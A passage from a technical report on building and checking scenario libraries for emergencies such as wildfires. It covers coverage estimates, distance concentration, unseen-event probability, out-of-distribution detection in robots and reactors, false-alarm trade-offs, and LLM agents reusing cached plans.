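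Researchers who test automated cars express coverage as a percentage. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) describes more than 200,000 driving scenarios in ten categories, all drawn from HighD, a set of recordings of motorway traffic. Coverage reached 100 percent under certain conditions. The metrics compare the scenarios with the conditions the car is meant to handle and with the recorded data, but the paper leaves the question of whether the recordings are complete to future work. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage more broadly, as the degree to which a data set contains all the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in a system's domain, and notes that exposing a system to every event is usually impractical. A percentage can therefore mislead if the list it is measured against is incomplete. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous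 Systems* (2025) addresses this by treating the true mix of driving conditions as unknown and comparing the test scenarios with an estimate of it.

### Why distances lose contrast

Adding variables also makes it harder to tell a close scenario from a distant one. The squared distance between two situations is a sum with one term per variable. If the variables are independent, the sum grows in proportion to their number, $m$, but its random variation grows only with $\sqrt m$, so distances bunch around their average. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, gives the standard deviation of the distance, divided by its mean, as approximately

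$$\frac{\sigma}{2\mu\sqrt m}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of one variable's squared difference. For variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, this works out at about $0.59/\sqrt m$. Distances then vary by about 21 percent around their mean with eight variables, and by about 2 percent with 768, a common length for a text embedding.

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (1999), proved a more general result that does not require independent variables. If the variance of the distance, divided by its squared mean, shrinks to zero as variables are added, the nearest point ends up almost as far away as the farthest. To measure how quickly this happens, they ran 1,000 queries on a million random points. With one variable, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. With ten variables the ratio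 was about ten, and with 20 it was four. The ratio would be even smaller for a library of a few thousand scenarios, because its nearest scenario would usually be farther away.

The theorem has exceptions, and some may apply to fires. Beyer and colleagues also generated points that had up to 100 variables but lay on a flat plane, and these behaved like two-dimensional data. Hot days tend to be dry, so eight fire variables may vary in only three or four independent ways. However, correlation alone doesn't prevent the loss of contrast. In another of their tests, every variable was correlated with every other, and contrast fell almost as fast as with independent variables.

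Clustered data are another exception. If stored scenarios form tight groups and the live fire falls inside one, that group is clearly the closest. But if the fire falls outside all of them, choosing the nearest group is as unreliable as choosing the nearest point in scattered data. Distances are therefore least informative when the fire is unfamiliar and the choice most needs checking.

Search engines find useful neighbours among learned embeddings every day, even though each embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2025) explains this through stability. A search is stable if a slight change to the query does not radically change its nearest neighbours. For large databases, this holds if the relative spread of distances does not vanish as the dimension grows. Lopez Fune's experiments used random points instead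 of learned embeddings, so they show what happens without the structure that training produces.

Lakshman and colleagues also prove that a filter can stabilise a search, in the sense of creating a contrast in distance between the nearest and farthest entries. The filter adds a large penalty to the distance of every scenario that lacks a required attribute, such as a closed bridge. This pushes the mismatched scenarios away, but the matching ones can still all be almost equally far from the live fire.

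When two scenarios match the current situation almost equally well, a small error in a wind reading could change which one the system retrieves. This matters if one plan is to attack and the other is to evacuate, but not if both scenarios have the same plan. A search that isn't affected by small errors can still return the same wrong plan every time.

### Estimating what the log has missed

A fire service can use its log of real incidents to estimate how often it will meet something new. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

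$$P(\text{next incident is of an unseen kind})\approx\frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of logged incidents and $f_1$ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. If a log has 400 incidents and 36 kinds occurred once, the estimate is 9 percent.

We can see why by removing each incident from the log in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 399. It doesn't for 36 of the 400 incidents, so 9 percent of them would have been new to a service that had seen all the others. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that the estimate is accurate for large logs, even if the number of possible kinds is infinite.

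A log of 400 is not very large. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at between 0.608/*n* and 0.618/*n*, which for 400 incidents means a typical error of about four percentage points. A firm guarantee is much weaker. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give an upper limit that holds with probability $1-\delta$:

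$$\frac{f_1}{n}+(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

At 95 percent confidence, the fire service could say only that the chance is below 34 percent.

More data may lower the estimate only slowly. Li and colleagues sampled sessions in which AI agents wrote code, and sorted the failures into 538 kinds. Across 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session would contain an unseen kind of failure fell only from about 15 percent to just below 10 percent.

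The result also depends on what counts as a kind. If "forest fire" is one kind, almost nothing will be new, and if wind speeds 1 km/h apart count as different kinds, almost everything will be. For choosing plans, a kind should be a group of incidents that the same plan can handle. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show the effect of the definition using 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor, in six steps, gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement, in three steps, gave 78. With a still finer division, about 95 percent of what the sensors would record in use belonged to kinds with fewer than five recordings in the set.

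These counts also suggest that a full grid overstates the problem. Fourteen activities, six tilts and three intensities make 252 combinations, but only 78 occurred. Some of the others may be physically impossible, like a blizzard in a heatwave, and some may not have happened yet. The recordings can't show which are which.

### Why the estimate needs real incidents

For simulated scenarios, the Good-Turing formula measures only the designers' choices. If they simulate every combination on a grid once, every kind of fire has occurred once, and the estimated chance that the next fire is of a new kind is 100 percent. If they simulate each combination twice, the estimate drops to zero, although the library covers the same fires.

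Engineers can still use the log of real incidents to check a simulated library, provided they built the library without looking at the log. Suppose the library has no adequate scenario for 20 of the 36 kinds that occurred once. The engineers then add every kind in the log that the library lacked. By the same reasoning as before, the chance that the next incident is of a kind still missing from the library is about 20 in 400, or 5 percent, compared with 9 percent without the simulations.

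The estimate assumes that incidents occur independently and that future incidents come from the same mix as past ones. One lightning storm can start 30 similar fires, and the service learns less from these than from 30 separate fires. Climate change alters the mix. Li and colleagues show how to correct for a known change by weighting each incident by how much more or less common its conditions will become. Suppose strong-wind fires were 10 percent of the log, will be 30 percent of future incidents, and account for 12 of the 36 single occurrences. Each of those 12 then gets a weight of 3, each of the other 24 gets a weight of about 0.78, and the estimate rises from 9 percent to about 14 percent.

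This correction requires knowing what share of future fires will have strong winds. It also fails for anything that could not have appeared in the log. If a town builds its first battery warehouse, reweighting earlier fires cannot represent a fire there.

The estimate also doesn't account for severity. The unseen 9 percent could all be harmless oddities, or it could include a fire that destroys a town. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each kind by its consequences, but someone has to assign weights to kinds that have never occurred. Li and colleagues note that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to appear in the sample can cause unlimited damage.

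### Coverage when one plan serves many situations

A library can be much smaller than a full grid if each plan works in many situations. *Remembering To Forget* (Smyth and Keane, 1995) develops this idea for case-based reasoning, defining the coverage of a case as the set of problems it can solve and the reachability of a problem as the set of cases that can solve it. A case is pivotal if no other case can solve its problem, so deleting it leaves that problem unsolvable. It is auxiliary if another case solves all the same problems and more, so deleting it doesn't reduce the range of problems the library can solve.

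Smyth and Keane tested several deletion rules on a program that valued houses and could store at most 75 cases. It began with 50 cases, enough to solve all 160 test problems, and added new ones as it worked. When it deleted auxiliary cases first and pivotal ones last, it could still solve every problem. Random deletion reduced its competence to 86 percent of the original level, and deleting the cases that saved the least time reduced it to 80 percent. The time a case saves depends partly on how often the program uses it, so in an emergency library this last rule would tend to delete the plan for a rare, severe fire.

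Smyth and McKenna (2000), in *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model*, select a small set of cases with the same coverage as the full library. Their procedure takes the case that covers the most others, removes the cases it covers, and repeats until none remain. *Remembering to Add*, by Zhu and Yang, also builds a library by adding cases rather than by removing them from a larger one.

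Smyth and McKenna's tests used descriptions of package holidays and houses, and counted a problem as solved if its similarity to the retrieved case exceeded a threshold. This criterion would be circular for an emergency library, because it assumes that similar fires need the same plan. A better test is to try each scenario's plan in the other scenarios, and count scenario A as covering scenario B only if A's plan has low regret in B.

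A deeper difficulty is that both papers use the library itself as a sample of future problems, since nobody can list them all. If no stored fire combines a strong wind with half the usual crews, no test problem does either, so the library can score 100 percent despite that gap. Testing on logged incidents avoids this, at least for the kinds of fire in the log.

Coverage is also a poor measure of a library's performance when some problems are much more common than others. Leake and Wilson (2000) make this point in *Remembering Why to Remember*, where they argue against choosing cases by competence alone. For example, a library with plans for 95 of 100 kinds of fire fails 40 percent of the time if the other five kinds make up 40 percent of incidents.

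### Placing scenarios where the plan changes

In the earlier river example, crews should defend the river in winds below 70 km/h and fall back to the road in stronger ones. Two scenarios, one on each side of 70 km/h, are enough to cover every wind speed, but retrieval by distance works well only if they are in the right places. With scenarios at 60 and 100 km/h, a fire in a 75 km/h wind is closer to the first, so the system recommends the river plan, with a regret of 1,600 hectares. With scenarios at 69 and 71 km/h, the system recommends the right plan on both sides of 70 km/h.

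Without simulating every speed, engineers can find the wind speed at which the required plan changes. They compare the plans needed at 0, 50 and 100 km/h, keep the half of the range whose ends need different plans, and repeat with that half. Seven halvings narrow the range to less than 1 km/h and require simulating nine wind speeds, compared with 101 at intervals of 1 km/h.

The search still saves scenarios when there are more variables, but the saving is limited. If engineers repeat the search for every combination of seven other variables at five levels each, they need 78,125 searches and about 700,000 scenarios, compared with 7.9 million for an even grid with the same precision in wind speed.

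The search can also miss a change in the best plan. If the same plan is best at both ends of the range, the search stops, even if a different plan is best somewhere in between. Engineers could get some protection by starting with a coarse, even grid and adding scenarios wherever neighbouring points have different best plans. They would still miss any region that fits entirely between grid points, and even a small region can contain a severe fire.

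### When the simulation is wrong

A library can contain the right scenario and still lead to the wrong plan if the simulator mispredicted the outcome. Suppose a stored fire matches the live one in every measured condition, and its plan is to clear a firebreak 2 km ahead, which takes three hours. In the simulation, the fire spreads at 0.5 km/h and reaches the firebreak after four hours. If the real fire spreads at 0.8 km/h, it gets there after two and a half hours, while the crews are still working.

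A finer grid would not prevent this error, because more runs of the same simulator would bring the closest scenario nearer to the live fire but repeat any mistake in the simulator's physics. The similarity score would not reveal the problem at the start either, when all the measured conditions agree. If the system also compared how the fire grows, as Morsali and Khajavi propose, the score would fall once the real fire had spread farther than the simulated one. The system might then switch to a stored fire with a stronger wind and the right speed of spread. The plan for that fire could suit the real one better, but the crews would already have lost time.

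The S-net trials could not measure this kind of error, because the network had not yet recorded a real tsunami to compare with the simulations. Yamamoto and colleagues also assume that the sea surface moves exactly as the seabed does, and all at once. Their similarity measures allow for a time shift, which can correct for a delay but not for a wave of the wrong size.

Engineers can look for simulator error by comparing simulations with measurements from real fires, or by running the same scenario in a second simulator built on different assumptions. If different plans perform best in the two simulators, the stored plan needs checking. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both simulators may contain the same error. Planners can also choose plans that leave a margin for error. A firebreak 3 km ahead would give the crews three and three-quarter hours even at the faster speed, but another kilometre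 of forest would be lost.

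## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar situations

To abstain in unfamiliar situations, a system needs a detector that recognizes them. In recent tests, the best detectors almost always caught large changes, such as a noisy sensor, but did little better than chance on some subtle ones. Unfamiliar emergencies are also rare, so even a good detector's alarms are mostly false.

### Scoring unfamiliarity

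The simplest score is the distance to what is already stored. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every embedding to length 1 and measures how far the new embedding $z$ is from its *k*-th nearest stored neighbour, $z_{(k)}$:

$$r_k(z)=\|z-z_{(k)}\|$$

With $k=1$, this ranks situations exactly as cosine similarity does, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2-2\cos$. A larger *k* prevents a single odd entry from making a strange situation look familiar. In a sparse scenario library, however, a fire may have only one close match, and a detector with $k=5$ would then reject a usable plan.

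Mahalanobis distance, which dates from 1936, measures how far a situation is from the average and takes account of which values normally go together:

$$D(x)=(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the stored situations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each value varies and how the values vary together. Suppose hot days in the fire log are usually dry, with a correlation of −0.8 between temperature and humidity. A fire that is 1.5 standard deviations hotter and 1.5 standard deviations drier than average scores 2.5. A fire that is equally hot but 1.5 standard deviations more humid than average scores 22.5, although neither value is unusual alone. The score can flag a new combination of ordinary values. It works poorly when the stored situations form separate groups, because the average may lie in the empty space between them.

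A third score comes from classifiers, networks trained to sort situations into known kinds. The network computes a number $a_c$ for each kind and converts these numbers into probabilities. Its confidence is the largest of them:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}},\qquad \text{confidence}=\max_c p_c$$

Low confidence counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. But the probabilities of the known kinds add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". If the scores for three kinds of fire are 8, 2 and 1, softmax gives a confidence of 99.7 percent in the first kind, even if the fire belongs to none of them.

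### Turning a score into an alarm

None of these scores has a natural cut-off. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets one by measuring the distance from each stored item to its *k*-th nearest neighbour and sorting the results. With 1,000 items and 5 percent false alarms allowed, the cut-off is the 950th smallest distance.

Conformal p-values turn this idea into a guarantee. Engineers set aside *n* normal situations that played no part in building the detector and compute a score $s_i$ for each, with higher scores meaning less familiar. The p-value of a new situation is

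$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s_i\ge s_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}$$

Suppose a fire service sets aside 199 past incidents, and four of them score at least as high as today's fire. The p-value is 5/200, or 0.025, so a system that raises an alarm at 0.05 or below would raise one.

If the new situation is normal, the chance of a false alarm at a cut-off of $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. This guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the 199 old incidents and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks, so it has a 5 percent chance of being among the ten highest. The guarantee holds for any way of computing the score.

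*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that exchangeability is not always realistic, because the order or location of observations can carry information. If summers are getting drier, this year's normal fires will score higher than those in the log, and false alarms will exceed 5 percent. Simulated scenarios are not exchangeable with real fires either, so the incidents set aside must be real.

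The guarantee is also an average over many possible sets of past incidents. With a single set of 199 and a target of 5 percent, the true rate typically falls between about 3.5 and 6.5 percent. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to choose a stricter cut-off that keeps the rate below the target with a stated probability. To be 90 percent sure of staying below 5 percent, this fire service would have to raise alarms only at p-values of 0.03 or less.

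More seriously, the guarantee doesn't cover missed detections. A detector that gave every fire a random score would keep its false alarms at 5 percent but catch only 5 percent of the unfamiliar fires. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why p-values tend to be too high when the set of supposedly normal incidents includes some unfamiliar ones. These high p-values lead to fewer false alarms than planned but also more missed detections.

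### Easy tests and near ones

Most benchmarks report the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

Results depend heavily on what researchers count as unfamiliar. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier tests on sensor data for taking their unfamiliar cases from a different data set. Brain recordings, for example, differ so much from factory sensor readings that almost any method can tell them apart. For a harder test, the team took 13 data sets, including hand gestures, epileptic seizures and road traffic. They trained networks on half the classes in each data set and used the other half as the unfamiliar cases.

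Most methods, including classifier confidence, performed poorly on this test. In one comparison, the researchers tried seven ways of altering the training data. The best gave an AUROC of only 0.63, averaged over all the detection methods. Methods that model the network's internal features did better. The fastest methods took about 0.2 milliseconds per sample, so computing time is no obstacle.

*OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), comes closer to a developing emergency. They used a simulated lunar lander described by eight numbers, including its position, speed and tilt, and fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights. They then ran 20 test flights for each of nine kinds of fault, introducing the fault a third of the way through the flight. The table gives the results of the best detector for seven of the faults. The last column shows the share of normal readings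 that would set off an alarm if the cut-off were low enough to catch 95 percent of faulty readings.

| Fault | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in every sensor | 0.999 | 0% |
| Readings jump to a new range | 0.997 | 1% |
| Every movement larger than normal | 0.927 | 17% |
| Engine control sticks | 0.919 | 51% |
| Movements grow gradually larger | 0.869 | 49% |
| Readings arrive late | 0.697 | 85% |
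| Movements larger only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% |

The late readings are hard to catch because each one is a normal reading from a few moments earlier. The detector that did best on them learns how the craft normally moves after each command and scores the difference between its prediction and what happens next. It also had the highest average AUROC over all nine faults, 0.874, compared with 0.649 for Mahalanobis distance. A fire system could similarly compare the fire's growth with the growth its stored scenario predicts.

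These figures are somewhat optimistic because the table reports whichever detector did best on each fault, while an operator would have to choose a detector before knowing which fault would occur. The results also come from a single simulated craft and depend on the fault's severity. For the fault that enlarges every movement, the AUROC fell from 0.927 at the highest severity tested to 0.608 at the lowest.

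Mittag and colleagues also show that a benchmark can overstate how well a detector works. One detector scored 0.901 at telling readings from late in a flight, after the fault, from readings early in the same flight. Its score fell to 0.539 when they compared faulty readings with normal ones from the same moment of a flight, because it had mostly been measuring how long the craft had been flying. A wildfire detector tested on calm mornings and dangerous afternoons could similarly get a high score by detecting the time of day.

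Mistakes in a benchmark can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data. The detector scored 0.326, worse than guessing, because it correctly treated that class as familiar. Fixing the error raised the score to 0.911.

### Nuclear plants and the answer "don't know"

In the 1990s, nuclear engineers began training neural networks to diagnose transients, which are disturbances, such as a leak or a pump failure, that push a reactor away from normal operation. The training examples came from simulators, so a real plant could always produce a transient that the network had not been trained on.

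Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1994) argued in *Nuclear power plants transient diagnostics using LVQ* that a diagnostic system should label an unfamiliar transient "don't know". To do so, it must measure how close the new data are to its training examples. The most popular networks of the time could not do this, a limitation noted in the paper's subtitle, "some networks don't know that they don't know".

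The following year, Bartal and colleagues demonstrated a probabilistic neural network on simulator data for Unit 1 of the San Onofre plant in California. This kind of network estimates how densely the training examples cluster around a new case, so a transient far from all of them gets a low value for every known diagnosis. Operators can also use the closest examples to understand the diagnosis, as they can with the retrieved case in case-based reasoning. The system combined its classifications over time, which made its diagnoses more accurate and consistent than classifications from a single moment.

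The problem was still difficult a decade later, when Embrechts and Benedek (2004) reported in *Hybrid identification of nuclear power plant transients with artificial neural networks* that "don't know" transients were especially challenging to identify.

### Can detection be learned at all?

A detector learns only from familiar situations but has to reject unfamiliar ones. Fang and colleagues asked in 2022 when this is possible in principle, meaning when a learner's error approaches the lowest achievable as its data grow, whatever the unfamiliar situations are.

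*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends that work, shows that when familiar and unfamiliar situations never overlap, detection is learnable only if the learner can choose from nearly every possible rule for sorting situations. The proof assumes one such rule is missing and constructs a set of situations for which learning then fails. Practical detectors choose from much narrower sets of rules, so none is guaranteed to handle every kind of novelty.

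Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the theory is too pessimistic given how detectors perform in practice. The strict definition of learnability requires one amount of data to be enough for every problem. If the amount can vary with the problem, detection becomes learnable in several cases that the strict definition rules out, and Garov and Chaudhuri give algorithms for them. This is of limited help to an emergency service, which can't know in advance how much data its next unfamiliar fire would require.

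*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the more practical objection that neither distance-based scores nor confidence scores measure whether an input comes from somewhere new. Distance-based scores measure whether a network's features for an input are far from those it produced in training, so they can miss a new input that looks exactly like something familiar. Confidence scores measure whether the network is unsure which known label to assign, which can also happen when a familiar input is ambiguous.

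In one experiment, a network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart was shown dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The training task didn't require telling cats from dogs, so the network gave them similar features. On the harder image sets, even a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate the two using the network's features, so a better distance formula would not solve the problem.

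The researchers also kept only the features most useful for spotting a particular kind of novelty. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the features that helped detect one kind worsened detection of others, so designers who don't know what the novelty will be can't choose the right features.

Training a plan library's embeddings to reflect the form of the solution, as Marom did, helps a system choose among known plans, but the network can then discard information that never affected the choice in its training data. If no stored plan depends on whether a battery warehouse is nearby, the embedding of a fire next to one may look like that of an ordinary fire.

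*Decodable but Not Detectable* supports one of Li and colleagues' findings, that detectors do worse than classifiers trained on examples of the unfamiliar cases. It adds that a faulty benchmark can exaggerate a detector's failure, and that this part of the problem can be fixed. Designers can also use embeddings from general-purpose models, which learned to distinguish far more things than any one task requires. Robotics researchers have tried this, but some of the distinctions these models make have nothing to do with safety.

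### Robots that check for unfamiliar scenes

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system built for drones and similar machines. It is the robot system closest to a plan library, with a fast check for unfamiliar scenes, a slower language model that judges whether they are dangerous, and a few fallbacks prepared in advance, such as landing in a field.

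1. Before deployment, the system stores embeddings of scenes in which the robot operated safely.
2. During operation, it computes the embedding of each new scene and compares it with the stored ones. The simplest score is the highest cosine similarity, with its sign reversed.
3. If the score is above the 95th percentile of the scores for normal scenes, the system raises an alarm. Each normal scene is compared only with the others, since it would match itself perfectly.
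4. The language model reads a description of the scene and decides whether to continue or to use one of the fallbacks.
5. While the language model works, the flight controller follows a path from which the robot can still reach every fallback on offer. This usually makes the robot slow down.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot will reach the chosen fallback within a fixed time if the language model answers before a deadline. In 500 simulated drone scenarios, AESOP reached the fallback every time. A planner that ignored the language model's delay succeeded in 23 percent of them, and one that began planning only after detecting danger succeeded in 15 percent. These figures don't measure whether the chosen fallback was the right one.

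The fast check took a few hundredths of a second. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the language model's answer, but in timing tests on the drone's computer, GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average when it reasoned step by step, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1. A real drone therefore needs a faster model, or fallbacks that stay within reach for much longer than 1.5 seconds.

The researchers tested the language model's judgement by giving it unusual scenes from an air-taxi service and asking whether to continue or fall back. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, chose a fallback in 89 percent of the dangerous scenes and 10 percent of the harmless ones. In a demonstration with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast check, and GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly let the drone land. When another drone occupied the landing site, the system diverted the drone to the alternative site.

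The fast check worked well on text descriptions of three kinds of robot. Its accuracy depended more on the variety of normal objects and situations in the store than on the number of scenes. A model with 110 million parameters often did better than larger ones. Several scores, including cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance, worked about equally well.

The most informative experiment used a driving simulator with anomalies such as a stop sign printed on a billboard. The best language embedding caught 95 percent of the anomalies with 5 percent false alarms when given correct text descriptions of the objects in view. Embeddings of camera images caught 86 percent at the same false alarm rate. But the stored images included normal views from the routes where the anomalies appeared. When the researchers removed those routes, false alarms rose to 57 percent. The image embeddings reflected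 a street's appearance as well as its meaning, so an ordinary new street often counted as an anomaly.

A wildfire system that compares drone images could have the same problem in its first week in a new valley. Text descriptions avoid it because they leave out the colour of the trees, but they can also leave out something important, such as the closed bridge in the earlier example of perceptual aliasing.

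### Successors at sea and in the air

Several members of the same group later worked on the slow step. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, which does most of its reasoning before an alarm. While a drone flies normally, a vision-language model picks out possible landing places, and a language model lists about ten general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". After an alarm, the system takes about 1.3 seconds to plan a route that avoids any place whose description is too close to one of those dangers.

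FORTRESS measures how close a situation is to danger rather than how far it is from normal, so it can treat a ladder as safe and a person on a ladder as unsafe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe descriptions, was 97 percent for boats, 90 percent for road vehicles and 90 percent for a walking robot on a construction site. Each figure comes from whichever of several embedding models did best in that setting. The best model for boats was 73 percent accurate for the walking robot, and the best model for the robot was 72 percent accurate for boats. Choosing the right model requires labelled examples of danger, which a new deployment may lack. FORTRESS also relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm.

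Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, adapted the approach to small autonomous vessels, which need a safe manoeuvre while a remote operator takes over. The system shows a vision-language model a camera image with numbered paths drawn on it, and the model picks one path or tells the vessel to hold its position. For each of 40 harbour scenes, at least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable. The scenes showed fires, people in the water, warning signs and flags marking divers below.

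The best setup, which took the majority choice of three GPT-5 runs, picked an acceptable path in 68 percent of scenes. With only 40 scenes, the true figure could be anywhere from 52 to 80 percent. Always holding position was acceptable in 45 percent of scenes, and always steering to starboard in 50 percent. The models described scenes better than they chose paths, with a best description score of 0.87 out of 1. Most of the poor descriptions were of small, easily missed things, especially diver flags.

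The researchers report only small-scale evidence that the alert step works in maritime scenes. In the five runs at sea, they raised the alert by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path. These runs show that the handover works on a real vessel, but not that the whole chain would start by itself when needed.

A robot can also watch for the effects of an unfamiliar situation. The system in *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) compares a robot's intended path with its actual path, and consults a vision-language model only when the difference exceeds a calibrated threshold. This can catch a hazard that looks ordinary, such as slippery ground, but only after the robot has started to go off course. In a wildfire, the equivalent signal would be the fire crossing a line that planners expected to hold.

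### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 incident in 200 is outside the library, and a detector matches the best error rates from the driving simulator, catching 95 percent of these incidents and raising a false alarm for 5 percent of the others. Among 20,000 incidents, 100 are outside the library, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises false alarms for 995 of the 19,900 familiar incidents. Only 95 of the 1,090 alarms, about 9 percent, are correct.

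The alarm is still informative, since it raises the chance that an incident is unfamiliar from 0.5 to 9 percent, and without an alarm the chance falls to about 0.03 percent. But a duty officer who finds that ten out of eleven alarms are false may stop taking them seriously. The image embeddings caught 99 percent of anomalies on new routes, but with a false alarm rate of 57 percent, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real.

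For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5 percent. A second check can achieve much of this reduction. If GPT-4 did the second check with the same error rates as in the air-taxi test, it would keep about 85 of the 95 real alarms and 100 of the 995 false ones, so 46 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. However, about ten more incidents would be missed. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated errors, which is doubtful if both read the same faulty description.

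Another remedy is to check whether the signal persists. *SDVDiag* (2026), a diagnostic system for vehicle software, requires the anomaly score to stay above its threshold for at least five seconds and then, by default, asks the operator to confirm. The wait filters out brief spikes but not a persistent false alarm, such as one caused by an unfamiliar valley.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) describes how to limit the share of false alarms directly in a batch of cases, using conformal p-values. A fire service might review 200 incidents together and want no more than 10 percent of its alarms to be false, on average. With the standard procedure, it would flag a single unfamiliar incident only if that incident's p-value was at most 0.1/200, or 0.0005. The lowest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of normal incidents used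 for comparison, so the service would need at least 1,999 of them. It would also have to wait for the batch, so the method suits reviewing a season better than handling a live fire.

### Abstaining too often or too seldom

Suppose that, in the same 20,000 incidents, using the stored plan in an unfamiliar one has a regret of 100 and falling back in a familiar one has a regret of 2. The middle three rows of the table compare three cut-offs for a hypothetical detector.

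| Setting | Missed | False alarms | Real share of alarms | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 100 | 0 | – | 10,000 |
| Catches 50%, with 0.1% false alarms | 50 | 20 | 71% | 5,040 |
| Catches 80%, with 1% false alarms | 20 | 199 | 29% | 2,398 |
| Catches 95%, with 5% false alarms | 5 | 995 | 9% | 2,490 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 19,900 | 0.5% | 39,800 |

The setting whose alarms are most often right has twice the total regret of either of the two settings below it, because it misses half the unfamiliar incidents. A service that judges its detector by how often the alarms are right could therefore choose the wrong setting. Which of the two lower settings is better depends on the regret of a needless fallback. If that regret is 1 instead of 2, the more sensitive setting is better, with a total of 1,495 compared with 2,199.

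The sum is simplified, because it assumes that the stored plan fails in every unfamiliar incident and works in every familiar one.

A strict cut-off can also delay the alarm. In the lunar-lander tests, Mittag and colleagues took the detector with the highest average AUROC and set its cut-off at the highest score it had given in a set of normal flights. Few normal readings would exceed this cut-off, but it also missed many faulty ones. When every movement was larger than normal, the alarm came on average 297 steps after the fault, with only 334 steps left in the flight. Another detector, with a slightly lower AUROC and a looser cut-off, raised the alarm after 27 steps. A fire crew may already be in the wrong place if it takes several hours to learn that its plan was unsuitable.

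A sensitive detector's false alarms are easier to tolerate when the first response to an alarm causes little delay. When AESOP's fast check raises an alarm, the drone slows down and keeps its fallbacks within reach, but it doesn't abandon its task. If the language model then finds no danger, the drone has lost only a little time. A fire service could similarly respond to an alarm by keeping an escape route open and sending someone to look, while crews continue with the stored plan. Holding every crew back until a live simulation finishes would waste far more time, and with ten false alarms for every real one, most of those delays would be unnecessary.

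## Experiments on AI agents that reuse stored plans

AI agents built on language models often receive the same kinds of task, so developers have given them libraries where they store records of the tasks they finish. A record can be the full run, a short plan or a general lesson. When a new task arrives, the software usually computes its embedding, finds the stored tasks with the closest embeddings, and adds their records to the text that the language model reads. The model then adapts them to the new task. This can save money and raise accuracy, but in experiments agents also copied mistakes from the records they retrieved, and some stored answers with very high similarity scores were wrong for the new question.

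### Plans with the details removed

Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Plan Caching*, store plans so that an expensive model does not have to plan the same kind of task twice. Their system works in four steps:

1. A small language model reduces the request to a keyword that describes its purpose, such as "working capital ratio".
2. If the library has a plan under exactly that keyword, a cheap model adapts it to the new task.
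3. If it doesn't, a large model plans from scratch.
4. When a run planned from scratch succeeds, the system removes names, dates and numbers from the plan and stores the rest as a template.

For example, a question about Costco's 2019 accounts produces a template for looking up current assets and current liabilities and dividing the first by the second. The agent can then reuse the template for Best Buy in 2021. Zhang and colleagues compared keywords because comparing whole requests gave too much weight to details such as company names. Déjà Vu, the program for steel mills, had a similar problem when it favoured cases from the same mill layout.

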